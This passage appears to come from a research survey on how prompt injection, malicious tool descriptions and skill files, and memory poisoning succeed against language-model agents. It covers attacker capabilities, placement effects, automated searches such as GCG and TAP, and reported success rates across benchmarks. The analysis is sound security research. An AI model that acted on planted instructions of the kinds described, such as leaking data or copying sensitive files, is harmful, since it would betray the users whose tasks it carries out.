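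In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) proposed four kinds of constraint that researchers could choose from according to the situation. The altered text may have to keep its meaning, remain grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, or avoid arousing suspicion. Keeping the meaning and avoiding suspicion correspond closely to the conditions of preserved semantics and plausibility. They also examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms. In one example, the attack changed "riveting" to "baffling" in a film review. The classifier switched from positive to negative, which was arguably correct for the altered review.

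People rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that each attack's changes had preserved the meaning. The researchers required an average of 4 ("agree"), but the two attacks scored 3.28 and 2.70. They then tightened the similarity thresholds of the first attack, TextFooler, to match human judgement and added a grammar check. Its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. TextFooler's reported advantage over the other attack also came from looser constraints. When both used the same constraints, the other attack's search method did better.

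Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger survey for *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, with 378 participants, nine attacks and more than 3,000 texts. Participants gave 28.14% of the altered texts a different label from the original's. Some of that is ordinary labeling error, because they also mislabeled 11.22% of the unaltered texts, about 17 percentage points less. Two of the attacks reduced participants' accuracy to 55.4%, little better than guessing, while four others had no significant effect.

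Participants also identified 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered. The questionnaire had told them that a program might have replaced some words, so they were probably more alert than ordinary readers. All the texts were reviews, and results could differ for more formal writing. Still, the survey gives good reason to doubt success rates based only on automatic similarity scores.

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that this matters because fake news, hate speech and phishing have to work on people. A fake news story that evades a detector but makes no sense to readers fails, much as malware fails if it evades a detector but no longer runs. The argument is sound for text whose final reader is a person.

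The final reader of an injection is the agent, and the text doesn't have to preserve an original message. An attacker who adds a sentence to a web page can write something entirely new. At most, the rest of the page has to keep serving as cover. A job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, as in David C's example, presumably still wants the CV to read like one. The low validity rates from these surveys therefore don't justify discounting the success rates of injections. A study of injections still has to check whether the attacker got the outcome they wanted, which for an agent is usually an action.

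### Limits on distance

Researchers cap the size of changes to images, but this cap has no clear equivalent in text because, as Morris and colleagues point out, two different strings are never indistinguishable. A cap makes even less sense for injections. *Position* (2025), which argues that research on attacks against language models is making no progress, describes the space of possible injections as vast and unbounded. It concludes that this makes it hard to design a simple standard test for defences.

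Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows (10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰ possible sequences of 50 tokens. Most of them are useless to an attacker, so the size of that space doesn't make success easy. Even among distinct attacks that people submitted to two public competitions, only about 2% achieved their goal.

*AdversariaLLM* therefore compares attacks by effort instead of distance, recording the number of queries, the time taken and the amount of computation. It separates the effort of finding a prompt from that of sampling answers, since some attacks consist almost entirely of search and others send simple variations many times. These measures come closer to the effort an attacker would need, although they leave out the work of getting the text in front of an agent.

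Limits on distance can still be useful for proofs. Chen and colleagues studied safety detectors that randomly alter some tokens before judging a text. They could guarantee a GPT-4o-based detector's verdict against changes to about two tokens on average. For a detector based on Llama-3-8B, the average was about six tokens in a marked-off region at the end. Few plain-language instructions are that short. The guarantees hold within these limits, but nothing stops an attacker from exceeding them, as with Grosse and colleagues' limit of 20 features.

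### Who inspects the text

An agent may read a page that no person ever looks at, in which case there is nobody to convince. If someone does look, they see the page as the browser renders it, while the agent's software may extract text that the page hides from view. A page with a hidden instruction can therefore look ordinary to a human visitor even when a program that scans the extracted text can easily find the instruction.

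An automated filter can miss text that a human reader would find suspicious. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a filter that flags text with few characters per token. Ordinary words often have tokens of their own, but the tokenizer breaks text disguised with a cipher or an unusual encoding into many short pieces. A person might also notice such text. But a polite instruction in normal English has an ordinary number of characters per token, so this filter would not flag it, even in the middle of a recipe, where a careful reader would find it strange.

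Filters also differ from people in that an attacker with full access can calculate how to get past them. When Chen and colleagues optimized their attack against a model and a filter for improbable text together, the filter gave no measurable protection on any of the three models they tested. This is the worst case, and they stress that real attackers usually know less. Still, the result suggests that passing a known filter is better treated as part of the attacker's optimization than as a separate test at the end.

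Unlike a filter, the sanitizer in Dongol's model rewrites outside content before the language model receives it, for example by removing instructions, so it is a clear case of preprocessing. The literal condition that preprocessing leave the object unchanged suits text even less than it suited audio. An agent's software may strip a page's formatting, truncate the page or summarize it, and the attack survives if the instruction still has its effect afterwards. A summary might delete the planted sentence, but it might also restate it in the agent's own words, which a later filter would be less likely to flag.

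A person may also inspect the action instead of the text. Dongol compares two ways for a user to approve an outgoing message. If the approval covers the next message regardless of its content, an injected call can use it up to send private data. If it covers only the exact text the user saw, the monitor blocks any other message. In the second case, the outgoing message has to seem acceptable to the user, but the planted text can look strange or be invisible.

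## What can an attacker control through an agent's tools?

Most outside text reaches an agent through its tools. When an agent opens a web page, the page's author supplies the text and the browsing tool's publisher supplies the instructions for using the tool, so the two have different powers. Apruzzese and colleagues asked which parts of a network detector's input an attacker can set in practice, and the same question applies to an agent's context.

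### Results, descriptions and the tools themselves

Tool results are the easiest part to influence. Anyone can send an email, review a hotel or comment on a public software project, and an agent that reads the text receives it as a tool result. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) applies the usual limits of indirect injection, under which this attacker controls neither the system prompt nor the user's request. Someone who writes one email also does not control the other emails, pages and files that the agent reads for the same task.

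Tool descriptions enter the context before the agent calls any tool. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools that Anthropic introduced in 2024, each server supplies the names and descriptions of its tools. A skill, a newer addition, is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a job such as editing presentations. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Skill-Inject* that the system prompt lists only the skill's name, location and a short description, and the agent opens the full file when it judges the skill relevant. Third-party developers publish most skills on online marketplaces, and users rarely check them in depth. The plausible attacker is therefore a dishonest publisher or someone who has taken over a publisher's account.

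Whoever runs an external tool controls its description and its results. In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025), this attacker can't change the model or the rest of the context, and can't alter or directly call the agent's built-in tools, such as the command line.

| Control over | Who plausibly has it | When the agent reads the text | What stays out of reach |
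|---|---|---|---|
| A tool's results | Anyone who can email, post or comment | When a task leads the agent there | User's request, system prompt, tool descriptions, other results |
| A description or skill file | The publisher of the tool or skill | Description at the start, full skill file when the agent opens it | User's request, rest of the system prompt, other tools' results |
| The tool itself | Whoever runs it | Description at the start, results after each call | User's request, model, built-in tools, other tools' results |

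An attacker can send an email without the user's consent, but someone usually has to install a tool or skill. Tests tend to skip that step. In the threat model of *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026), the compromised skill is already in place when the test begins, and Xie and colleagues assume that the attacker has tricked the victim into connecting to the tool. Success rates for descriptions and tools therefore leave out what may be the attacker's hardest step, which makes them hard to compare with those for emails and web pages.

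### Searching for text that works

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compares two automated ways of attacking an agent through tool results. It uses AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which agents work with simulated office, banking, travel and team-chat software. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and marks a place for the attacker's text, such as the body of an email. A program then checks the simulated accounts, for example to see whether money has moved, so an agent's promise to carry out the attacker's goal doesn't count as a success. From more than 900 pairs, the researchers chose 80, with five user tasks and four attacker goals in each of the four settings.

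One of the attacks was GCG, the white-box search over tokens. It optimized 15 tokens on each side of a plain statement of the attacker's goal to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The other, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), is black-box. One language model writes candidate texts, another scores the agent's response to each, and the search continues from the best candidates. In the terms used for malware, GCG is a gradient-driven search and TAP is a problem-driven one.

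The targets in the table are Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time of the experiments. The GCG figures for GPT-5 come from texts computed on open-weight models.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B, task known | Qwen3-4B, task unknown | GPT-5, task known | GPT-5, task unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 23.0% | 24.1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| TAP | 44.6% | 45.2% | 4.5% | 4.7% |

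The gradient seems to have contributed little. When Hofer and colleagues replaced it with random token choices in two of the four settings, the success rate on Qwen3-4B was about 33%, compared with about 25% for standard GCG. They suspect that the effect of changing a token is too irregular for a gradient to predict. Access to the model's internals gave the attacker no advantage in these runs, but they ran GCG for only 800 steps, and a longer search might do better.

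GCG also needed two filters to keep its results deliverable. One applies the reachability test from the previous section to each candidate. The other allows only printable ASCII characters (unaccented letters, digits and common symbols), because agents often receive tool results in formats such as JSON and YAML, and other characters may be altered in the conversion. For example, some software writes "é" in JSON as the six characters \u00e9, which a tokenizer splits differently. This conversion is a form of preprocessing, and the filter doesn't prevent every change, since JSON also puts a backslash before a quotation mark.

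### What the attacker knows about the task

In the "task known" tests, the attacker knew the user's exact request and the contents of the accounts, and could tailor the text to them. In the "task unknown" tests, the attacker looked for one text that would work across a sample of tasks:

maximize Σ P(yᵢ | C(cᵢ, z)), over the sample tasks i

As before, z is the attacker's text, and cᵢ is the text other people wrote for task i. C inserts z into cᵢ, and yᵢ is the output the attacker wants. If the attacker knows the task, the sum has only one term. The sample had 18 pairs from three settings, and the researchers held out the travel setting to test whether the attacker's text would work in a new setting.

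On average, attacks written without knowing the task succeeded almost as often as those written for it. Hofer and colleagues explain that the agent's context already contains the tool names and account details that the attacker lacks, so the text only has to get the model to use them. Against GPT-5, the general texts succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs, compared with about 14% for the tailored ones, although they worked less reliably on each pair. The general texts never succeeded against GPT-5 in the travel setting, so an attacker may not need to know the exact request but does seem to need some idea of what kind of tasks the agent handles.

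This result depended on having a strong model write the texts. When GPT-5-mini wrote them instead of GPT-5, TAP's success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7% when the attacker didn't know the task, but only from 44.6% to 36.6% when the attacker did. Knowing the task can therefore partly make up for using a weaker model.

In all these tests the attacker knew the agent's design, including its prompt templates and tools, and TAP also used the agent's responses. An outsider can't see how someone else's agent responds, but can probably build a similar agent around the same hosted model and practise on that, much as an attacker can buy a network detector and experiment on it.

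An attacker who can't query the target model has to hope that a text written for another model will also work on the target. Hofer and colleagues took GCG texts that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. The texts worked on the larger Qwen models between 22% and 36% of the time, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the general texts worked 7.7% of the time.

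These transfer tests used a single source model and only GCG's mostly unreadable texts. Readable texts may transfer better. *Where You Inject Matters* trained a model to write injections against GPT-4o, then tested them on the later GPT-5.4. The injections succeeded in 33.3% of 30 test cases, while three standard templates never succeeded. OpenAI made both models, so this may be another case of transfer within a family.

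### Where the text appears

The main experiment in *Where You Inject Matters* tested the same injected text in different places. The researchers built 30 long tasks in coding, tool use and office work, with 36 places where an injection could appear. They counted only runs in which the agent had read the text. An agent based on GPT-5.4 followed the text 2.6 times as often when it appeared in a project's documentation files as when it appeared in the project's code or data files.

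Most of that difference came from two of the seven injected coding tasks, which asked the agent to list the project's files and to write an insecure database query. GPT-5.4 complied 86% and 79% of the time when the injected text was in the README, the file that introduces a project, and between 11% and 30% of the time when it was in code or data files. For a task that asked for discriminatory code, it complied 10% of the time when the text was in code files and 0% when it was in the README. The user's prompt also told the agent to look through the project first, including any documentation, which may have given the documentation extra authority.

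An attacker can exploit this trust only by getting text into the file. In many software projects, a README changes only with a maintainer's approval, while a data file may come straight from an outside supplier. If an attacker can reach only the data file, the README figures overstate the danger. But the sources an agent trusts most aren't always the hardest to write to. In the tool-use tests, GPT-4o followed 55% to 64% of injections in web pages and reviews, which strangers can often write, and 19% to 36% of those in emails.

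The attacker also needs the agent to open the file:

P(success) = P(agent reads the text) × P(success, given that it reads the text)

Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the two documentation files in fewer than 5% of its runs, but opened code and data files in 77% to 88%. Even if it followed every instruction in the documentation, an attack there would succeed in fewer than 5% of runs. The study's success rates leave out how often the agent opens each file, so they measure how readily it follows instructions it reads there, not how much an attacker gains by planting them.

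The position of the attacker's text within a document had a less consistent effect. In the tool-use tests against GPT-4o, text at the end succeeded 51.2% of the time, compared with 39.5% at the start. In the coding tests against GPT-5.4, the rates were 13.0% at the end and 12.6% at the start. Outsiders can often only append text, as when they comment on a page, and these results suggest that this restriction does little to reduce their success.

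### Newer models and attackers who can only add text

Some newer models seemed almost immune to the same fixed text. GPT-5.6 followed at most 0.6% of the injections in any of the study's three areas, and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 followed at most 2.6%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 67.0% in coding and 65.3% in office work, so newer models are not always resistant. The low rates also don't show that the other models would resist a different text.

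*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), another benchmark, changes the attacker's goal instead. The attacker can insert an instruction at a set place in a document, message or tool result, but can't edit, delete or reorder anything already there. This resembles malware attacks that only add features to an app. The restriction probably protects a language model less, because an added sentence can change how the model interprets the surrounding text, while added features can't lower a monotonic malware detector's score.

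Gong and colleagues compared the benchmarks' original attacker goals, which usually have nothing to do with the user's task, with goals close to that task. Some of the close goals were to introduce an error, such as scheduling a payment for the wrong day, and others were to make a harmful change. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on AgentDojo.

| Model | Original goal | Related error | Related harm |
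|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |

AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, gave similar results for errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 2.1% for the original goals and 32.0% for related errors, and Claude Opus 5's was 0.0% and 16.5%. A low score on AgentDojo's original goals is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist an instruction that looks like part of the job.

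The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the success checks differ. For most related goals, a program checks whether the agent made a particular tool call with the right key details. For the original goals, it checks whether the accounts changed as the attacker wanted. The language model that wrote the attacks also knew the user's request and the correct next step, which a stranger would usually have to guess. Many attackers would gain little from making a payment go out a day late. Related harm is closer to what an attacker might want, and its figures are much lower, although still above those for the original goals.

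### Starting a task and finishing it

An agent can begin to follow an injected instruction and then fail to carry it out. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured both stages with web agents on copies of Reddit and the software-development site GitLab. The attacker could write posts, issues and comments but couldn't change the page layout, create pop-ups or edit what others had written. The researchers chose these limits because many earlier tests had given the attacker control of the whole page. They point out that someone who controls a shop's checkout page can collect credit card numbers without hijacking any agent.

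The 84 tests combined 21 attacker goals with two user tasks and two ways of writing the injection. A language model judged whether the agent had turned away from the user's task, and a program checked whether the attacker's goal had been reached. Depending on the model and its defences, agents started on the attacker's task in roughly 17% to 86% of tests but finished it in at most 17%. OpenAI's o1 had the highest rates, starting the attacker's task in 85.7% of tests and finishing it in 16.7%, or about a fifth of those it started. GPT-4o-mini, with a defence that gives web content the lowest authority, started the attacker's task in 53.6% of tests and never finished it.

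Most realistic goals took several steps, and agents clicked on the wrong things or drifted back to the user's task before finishing. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". Counting only the attacks that agents begin would be like counting malware that evades a detector without checking that it still runs. But a better agent might complete the same attack next year, so counting only completed attacks could understate the risk.

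Some evidence suggests that newer agents less often try to follow an injection and fail. Among injections that GPT-4o read but that failed in the tool-use tests of *Where You Inject Matters*, 18.0% failed because the agent tried to comply and couldn't. For GPT-5.4 the share was zero; it ignored 66.8% of the failed injections and refused the other 33.2%. These agents called tools directly, which is easier than clicking through a website, so web agents may keep failing this way for longer. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, a later test of six models, found that injections diverted web agents in 25% of tasks on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

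The distinction also affects automated attacks. TAP used a language model to judge from the agent's first response whether an attack was working. Of the attempts it judged successful, only 52.3% passed AgentDojo's final check on Qwen3-4B and 29.4% on GPT-5. GPT-5 often asked the user for more details instead of acting, which stopped the attack because the attacker couldn't reply.

Evtimov and colleagues also tested attackers who didn't know the user's task. Unlike in the AgentDojo tests, this made a clear difference. Claude Sonnet 3.7 started on the attacker's task in 32% of tests instead of 50%, and its completion rate fell from 3.6% to zero. The researchers wrote their general text by hand, whereas TAP had searched for text that worked on many tasks, which probably explains much of the contrast.

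### Descriptions and skill files

Instructions in a tool's description can influence an agent even if it never calls that tool. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with descriptions of 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. The researchers added a tool with a malicious description and gave the agent an ordinary request. An attack succeeded if the agent called one of the server's legitimate tools to do what the attacker wanted. Across 20 model settings, 36.5% of attacks succeeded on average, and OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable at 72.8%. No model refused more than 3% of the time. The researchers recorded which tool the agent chose to call and the details it supplied, so the success rates are closer to what *WASP* counts as attacks started than to attacks completed.

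At least one newer model has the same weakness. *Where You Inject Matters* also put its fixed text into a tool description in the coding tests, and GPT-5.4 followed it at least 97% of the time for five of the seven injected tasks. For one of the five, copying a sensitive system file, the rate was 100% when the text was in the tool description and 17% when it was in the README.

When Wang, Gao and colleagues moved attacks written for tool results into tool descriptions, almost none succeeded. They explain that these texts contain an instruction but not when to follow it, which matters if the agent reads them before it has a task. Testing one channel with attacks written for another can therefore make the tested channel look much safer than it is.

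Skill files make instructions even harder to separate from data, because the whole file consists of instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. A line that tells the agent to back up documents to an outside server may be company policy or theft, depending on who owns the server. Schmotz and colleagues therefore tested openly harmful instructions separately from ones whose legitimacy depends on the context. Agents carried out from 8.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 68.3% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini) of the openly harmful instructions. When given no policy on whether the action was allowed, they carried out 41% to 79% of the context-dependent ones.

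The study also varied how much of the skill the attacker controlled. The weakest attacker could insert text into the body of the file. Hiding the harmful part in a script that came with the skill raised success on the openly harmful instructions from 53.7% to 62.8%, often because the agent ran the script without reading it. Adding one sentence to the skill's short description raised average success across three models from 38.7% to 52.8%, according to the paper's table (its text gives a smaller increase). With a warning in the system prompt, the same addition raised success from 26.1% to 43.7%. The description also enters the system prompt, which may be why it can partly offset the warning. The user's task made little difference, which helps an attacker who publishes a skill without knowing what users will ask for.

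A malicious skill can take effect only if it passes any checks the marketplace runs and the agent then selects it. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collects 3,944 malicious skills that contain harmful code, harmful instructions or both. In an overview of this research, *SkillSecurer* (2026) reports that conventional scanners caught only 21% to 35% of instruction-based attacks, while detectors based on language models caught up to 98%. The low figures are unsurprising because a scanner that looks for dangerous code has little to detect in a file of plain English.

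Getting a malicious skill selected may be the harder step on a large marketplace. *Surviving the Router* (2026) uses a pool of about 80,000 skills, from which the agent's software must retrieve the right ones for each task. A malicious skill has to look more relevant than its harmless competitors and still contain text that makes the attack succeed once the agent opens it. Most of the success rates above apply to cases where the agent already has the malicious skill or description.

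## What must happen before a planted memory changes what an agent does?

An instruction planted in a tool result normally disappears with the rest of the context when the session ends. If the agent saves the instruction to memory, though, it can come back weeks later, when the user is working on something else. The attack works only if the agent writes the planted content to memory, retrieves it for a later task and then acts on it. Many tests skip at least one of these stages, so their success rates measure only part of the attack.

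### How content gets into memory and back out

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of long-term memory: facts about the user or the environment, records of past tasks and their outcomes, and procedures that the agent can reuse. They also identify four ways in which an agent writes to it:

- Something in the agent's input explicitly tells it to save a piece of information.
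- The system prompt tells the agent to save whatever seems useful, and the agent decides what qualifies.
- The software condenses a long conversation and stores the result.
- The agent turns a task it has just completed into a reusable procedure.

An explicit instruction largely determines the content of the memory entry. In the other three cases, a language model selects what to keep and generates the wording.

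Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the cycle with two functions:

- Write: Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)
- Retrieve: cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

When session t begins, ρ uses the user's request xₜ to select content cₜ from the memory, and the software adds cₜ to the context. When the session ends, U updates the memory with τₜ, the record of what happened.

U works differently in each of the five memory systems tested. Mem0 extracts individual facts and skips duplicates. A-MEM stores each session as a note, links it to related notes and may revise older ones. Graphiti turns sessions into a graph of people, things and the relations between them. Letta keeps a small core memory that goes into every session, plus archives it can search. Memora extracts facts and keeps links to the original sessions.

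To retrieve entries from memory, a system typically converts the request and every entry into vectors and returns the few entries closest to the request. Whether it returns a planted entry therefore depends on what else is in memory. If the system returns three entries and the planted one ranks fourth, the planted entry has no effect on that task.

### The chain of write, retrieval and use

Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, define success separately for each stage. Writing succeeds if the meaning that the attacker needs survives in memory, even in different words. Retrieval succeeds if an entry derived from the planted content is among those returned for a later request. Use succeeds if that entry moves the agent's answer, plan or tool calls towards the attacker's goal. The chance that the whole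 attack works is:

P(success) = P(write) × P(retrieval, given writing) × P(use, given retrieval)

Suppose the three chances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 (invented numbers). The whole chain succeeds 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 9% of the time. A test that puts the entry directly into memory skips the first stage and measures a success rate of 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. A test that also guarantees retrieval measures 50%. All three figures can be correct for the same attack on the same agent.

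The illustration assumes that an entry placed by hand is as easy to retrieve as one the agent wrote itself. Zang and colleagues tested this assumption on four published attacks against four memory systems. The systems retrieved the planted text 93.1% of the time when it was put directly into memory, but 77.9% of the time when it first passed through the system's own writing step. Skipping one stage of an attack can therefore also inflate the success rate measured at the next.

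### Attackers who can write to the store

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker the most access. The attacker can add a few entries directly to the agent's memory or knowledge base, and has white-box access to the model that converts text to vectors for retrieval. The user's later request must also contain a trigger, a short phrase the attacker chose in advance. The paper tests the attack on agents for driving, answering questions and managing health records, using GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 3.

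On average, all the entries the agent retrieved were malicious in 81.2% of tests. When that happened, the agent chose the attacker's action 59.4% of the time. The attack had its intended final effect in 62.6% of all tests, which is more than the 48% you get by multiplying the first two figures. One likely reason is that an attack can succeed when only some of the retrieved entries are malicious. Ordinary errors may also have counted as successes. In one setting with Llama 3, the health-records agent chose the attacker's action only 7.7% of the time after retrieval, yet 68.9% of tests counted as successes. Without an attack, that agent answered only 32.8% of queries correctly.

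The size of the memory store also mattered. The health-records agent normally starts with four entries, and nearly every attack the researchers tried worked against a memory that small, so they enlarged it to 700 entries to make the test harder.

They defend the assumption that the attacker has write access by pointing out that some agents rely on outside retrieval services or on sources anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. This is reasonable for a public knowledge base but less so for an agent's private memory, and it doesn't explain how the attacker would get the trigger into another user's request. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, object that attackers often can't access the memory or other users' queries.

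### Attackers who can only send queries

Dong and colleagues' attack, MINJA, needs only an ordinary user account. The attacker talks to the agent, which stores the conversations in a memory shared by all its users. In one test, the attacker tried to make a health-records agent look up the wrong patient when another user asked about a particular patient (the victim). Across three agents based on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, the attacker got the agent to produce the intended false reasoning in 98.2% of attempts. Two of the three agents stored every interaction, so producing the reasoning was enough to get it into memory. The attack then succeeded on 76.8% of later queries about the victim.

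The shared memory drew most of the objections. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) argue in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that attacking a personal assistant this way would require the user's credentials. Dash and colleagues exclude shared memory from their tests because it gives the attacker more power than they want to assume. Dong and colleagues reply that many agent frameworks do share memory, and that where they don't, an attacker could take over an account. Sharing is plausible in a hospital whose staff all use the same agent. The stolen-account argument is weaker, because someone who controls an account can often do the damage directly.

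The other objection is that legitimate entries compete with the planted ones. In the main MINJA experiments, the memory started with at most four entries, and the researchers mixed the attack with 30 or 50 ordinary queries, none of which concerned the victim. When they raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one set of health records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. On a second set of health records and a shopping task, it stayed above 80%.

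Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack on a health-records agent under less favourable conditions in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026). With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory started with six legitimate entries, two of them about the victim, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%.

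The attack failed at different stages on the two models. On GPT-4o-mini, the malicious instruction took effect in about 27% of the attacker's own queries, down from 100%. On Llama, that rate stayed close to 100%, but the agent still answered the later legitimate query correctly. Doubling the number of attack queries made little difference. When the agent retrieved ten memory entries instead of three, the attack's success rate rose to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama.

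Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder in a real hospital system with millions of records, but their experiment is too narrow to settle that. They used one pair of patients and one question, and ranked entries by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. This ranking strongly favours entries that mention the same patient in similar words. Together with MINJA's results on the other two tasks, the experiment suggests that the number of legitimate entries matters less than whether any of them closely match the victim's request.

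### Content that the agent finds through a tool

Since mid-2026, several studies have assumed an attacker who can only leave text in an email, document or web page, as in the single-session injections described in the previous section. This attacker cannot reach the memory or the agent's chat window.

In June, Dash and colleagues tested this attacker on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Each of their 3,240 cases has two parts. First the agent does a task that involves the planted text, and a language model checks whether the attacker's instruction has reached the memory. Then, in a new session, the agent receives a related request, and the test checks whether its response reflects the instruction.

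OpenClaw wrote the instruction to memory in 34.25% of cases and Hermes in 66.67%. Once written, the entry later influenced OpenClaw in 17.40% of cases and Hermes in 64.70%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives a combined rate for both steps of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Much of the gap comes from the agents' design. Hermes saves information more readily and loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw consults its memory only when the model searches it.

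These figures are not directly comparable with those for MINJA, because Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the share of cases in which the agent writes the instruction to memory, while Dong and colleagues use it for the share of later queries that the attack alters. The tests also simplified delivery for email, Slack and web browsing by placing the planted text in a block labeled as untrusted data instead of delivering it through a real tool call. That label may have made the agents more cautious.

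Torres and colleagues reported much higher rates in July. They adapted five memory systems to work as office assistants that handle email and calendar invitations, and ran them on four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Each assistant's memory held a simulated five-day working week. Across 16 scenarios, the assistants saved the planted content about 98% of the time, and it affected their behaviour in about 60% of tests.

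The write rate is high largely because the assistants in this setup automatically pass every incoming message to memory. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which rework messages before saving them, sometimes lost the planted content. ExpeL was also the least likely to act on it, which Torres and colleagues attribute to its storing past attempts as examples to learn from instead of facts to rely on. The attacker had also anticipated the later request in each test, which makes retrieval more likely than it would be for an arbitrary task.

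In September, Zang and colleagues retested the attack from Torres and colleagues, along with a version of MINJA they had adapted to work through tool results. They used 12 combinations of memory system and agent framework, and each memory held 1,000 legitimate entries, including the correct answers to the test questions. This time, the Torres attack got its content into memory 41.8% of the time and succeeded overall 32.0% of the time. The adapted MINJA succeeded 48.2% of the time.

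As with the Android attacks, the lower figures come from a team presenting a competing method, which succeeded in 73.4% of tests. But the change in conditions probably explains part of the drop. Enlarging the memory from 100 to 3,000 entries cut the retrieval rate of the team's own attack from 99% to 77% in the worst-affected setting. The whole chain still succeeded in 59% to 69% of tests with 3,000 entries, so a well-filled memory is only a partial defence.

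### One insertion and no further contact

MemoryDojo, published in November, tracks a planted instruction for longer than the other studies do. The attacker adds text to one tool result, usually in the first task, and never intervenes again. The agent then does ordinary tasks, each in a new session, while its memory system writes and retrieves as usual. Yang and colleagues built the benchmark's 155 sequences, each 3 to 60 tasks long, from AgentDojo's office, travel, banking and team-chat tasks.

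The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 sequences that stay within one of these areas. The attacker did not tailor the text here to the memory system.

| Memory system | Written to memory | Retrieved, share of later tasks | Acted on, share of later tasks | Sequences with at least one later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
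| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

A test that checked only whether the instruction reached memory would have rated four of the systems as almost equally vulnerable. Most of the differences between those four arise at retrieval. After retrieving the instruction, agents acted on it about 23% of the time with every system except Mem0, where the rate was 14%.

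The last two columns differ because the attacker needs to write the entry only once, while each later task is another chance for the agent to retrieve and use it. In the invented example above, the chain succeeds on any one task 9% of the time. If ten later tasks were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 0.6 × (1 − 0.85¹⁰), or about 48%. Real tasks are not independent, and with Letta the successes were concentrated in a few sequences, where the agent followed the instruction in nearly every later task. This is probably because anything that gets into Letta's core memory is present in every session.

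Yang and colleagues also tested text tailored to each memory system, which raised the share of later tasks affected to between 9% and 46%, depending on the system. With A-MEM, the agent followed the tailored instruction in 19% of the tasks where it first appeared but in 44% of later ones. A test that ended with the first session would have missed most of that effect. The results also depended on the model. With the same tailored text and Graphiti as the memory system, GPT-5.4 mini retrieved the instruction in 38% of later tasks but acted on it in only 0.3%, while Luna retrieved it in 31% and acted on it in 9%.

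The attack was weaker here too when the memory already held many conversations. In another test, the researchers used sequences that mixed all four areas and first loaded the memory with about 50 earlier conversations, and retrieval fell for every system. Letta retrieved the instruction in 8% of later tasks, down from 56% without the earlier conversations, and never acted on it. With Memora, the agent acted on it in 5.3% of later tasks, but this affected 45% of the sequences.

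None of these tests measures the whole process from an attacker's email to a changed action. In MemoryDojo, as in the studies by Dash, Torres and Zang and their colleagues, the agent always receives the planted text, so the results don't account for how likely the agent is to open the page or file containing it.

### Memory systems as preprocessing

Robustness to preprocessing, one of the four conditions for a realizable attack, has a fairly close counterpart in agent memory, because a memory system may drop duplicates, extract a few facts or merge a new entry with an old one. Torres and colleagues point out that Zombie Agents, an earlier attack through web pages, relies on the agent storing the same content hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent. Retrieval can also lose content. In one banking run with Graphiti, the memory held the planted text word for word, but the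 facts Graphiti returned for the next request did not include it.

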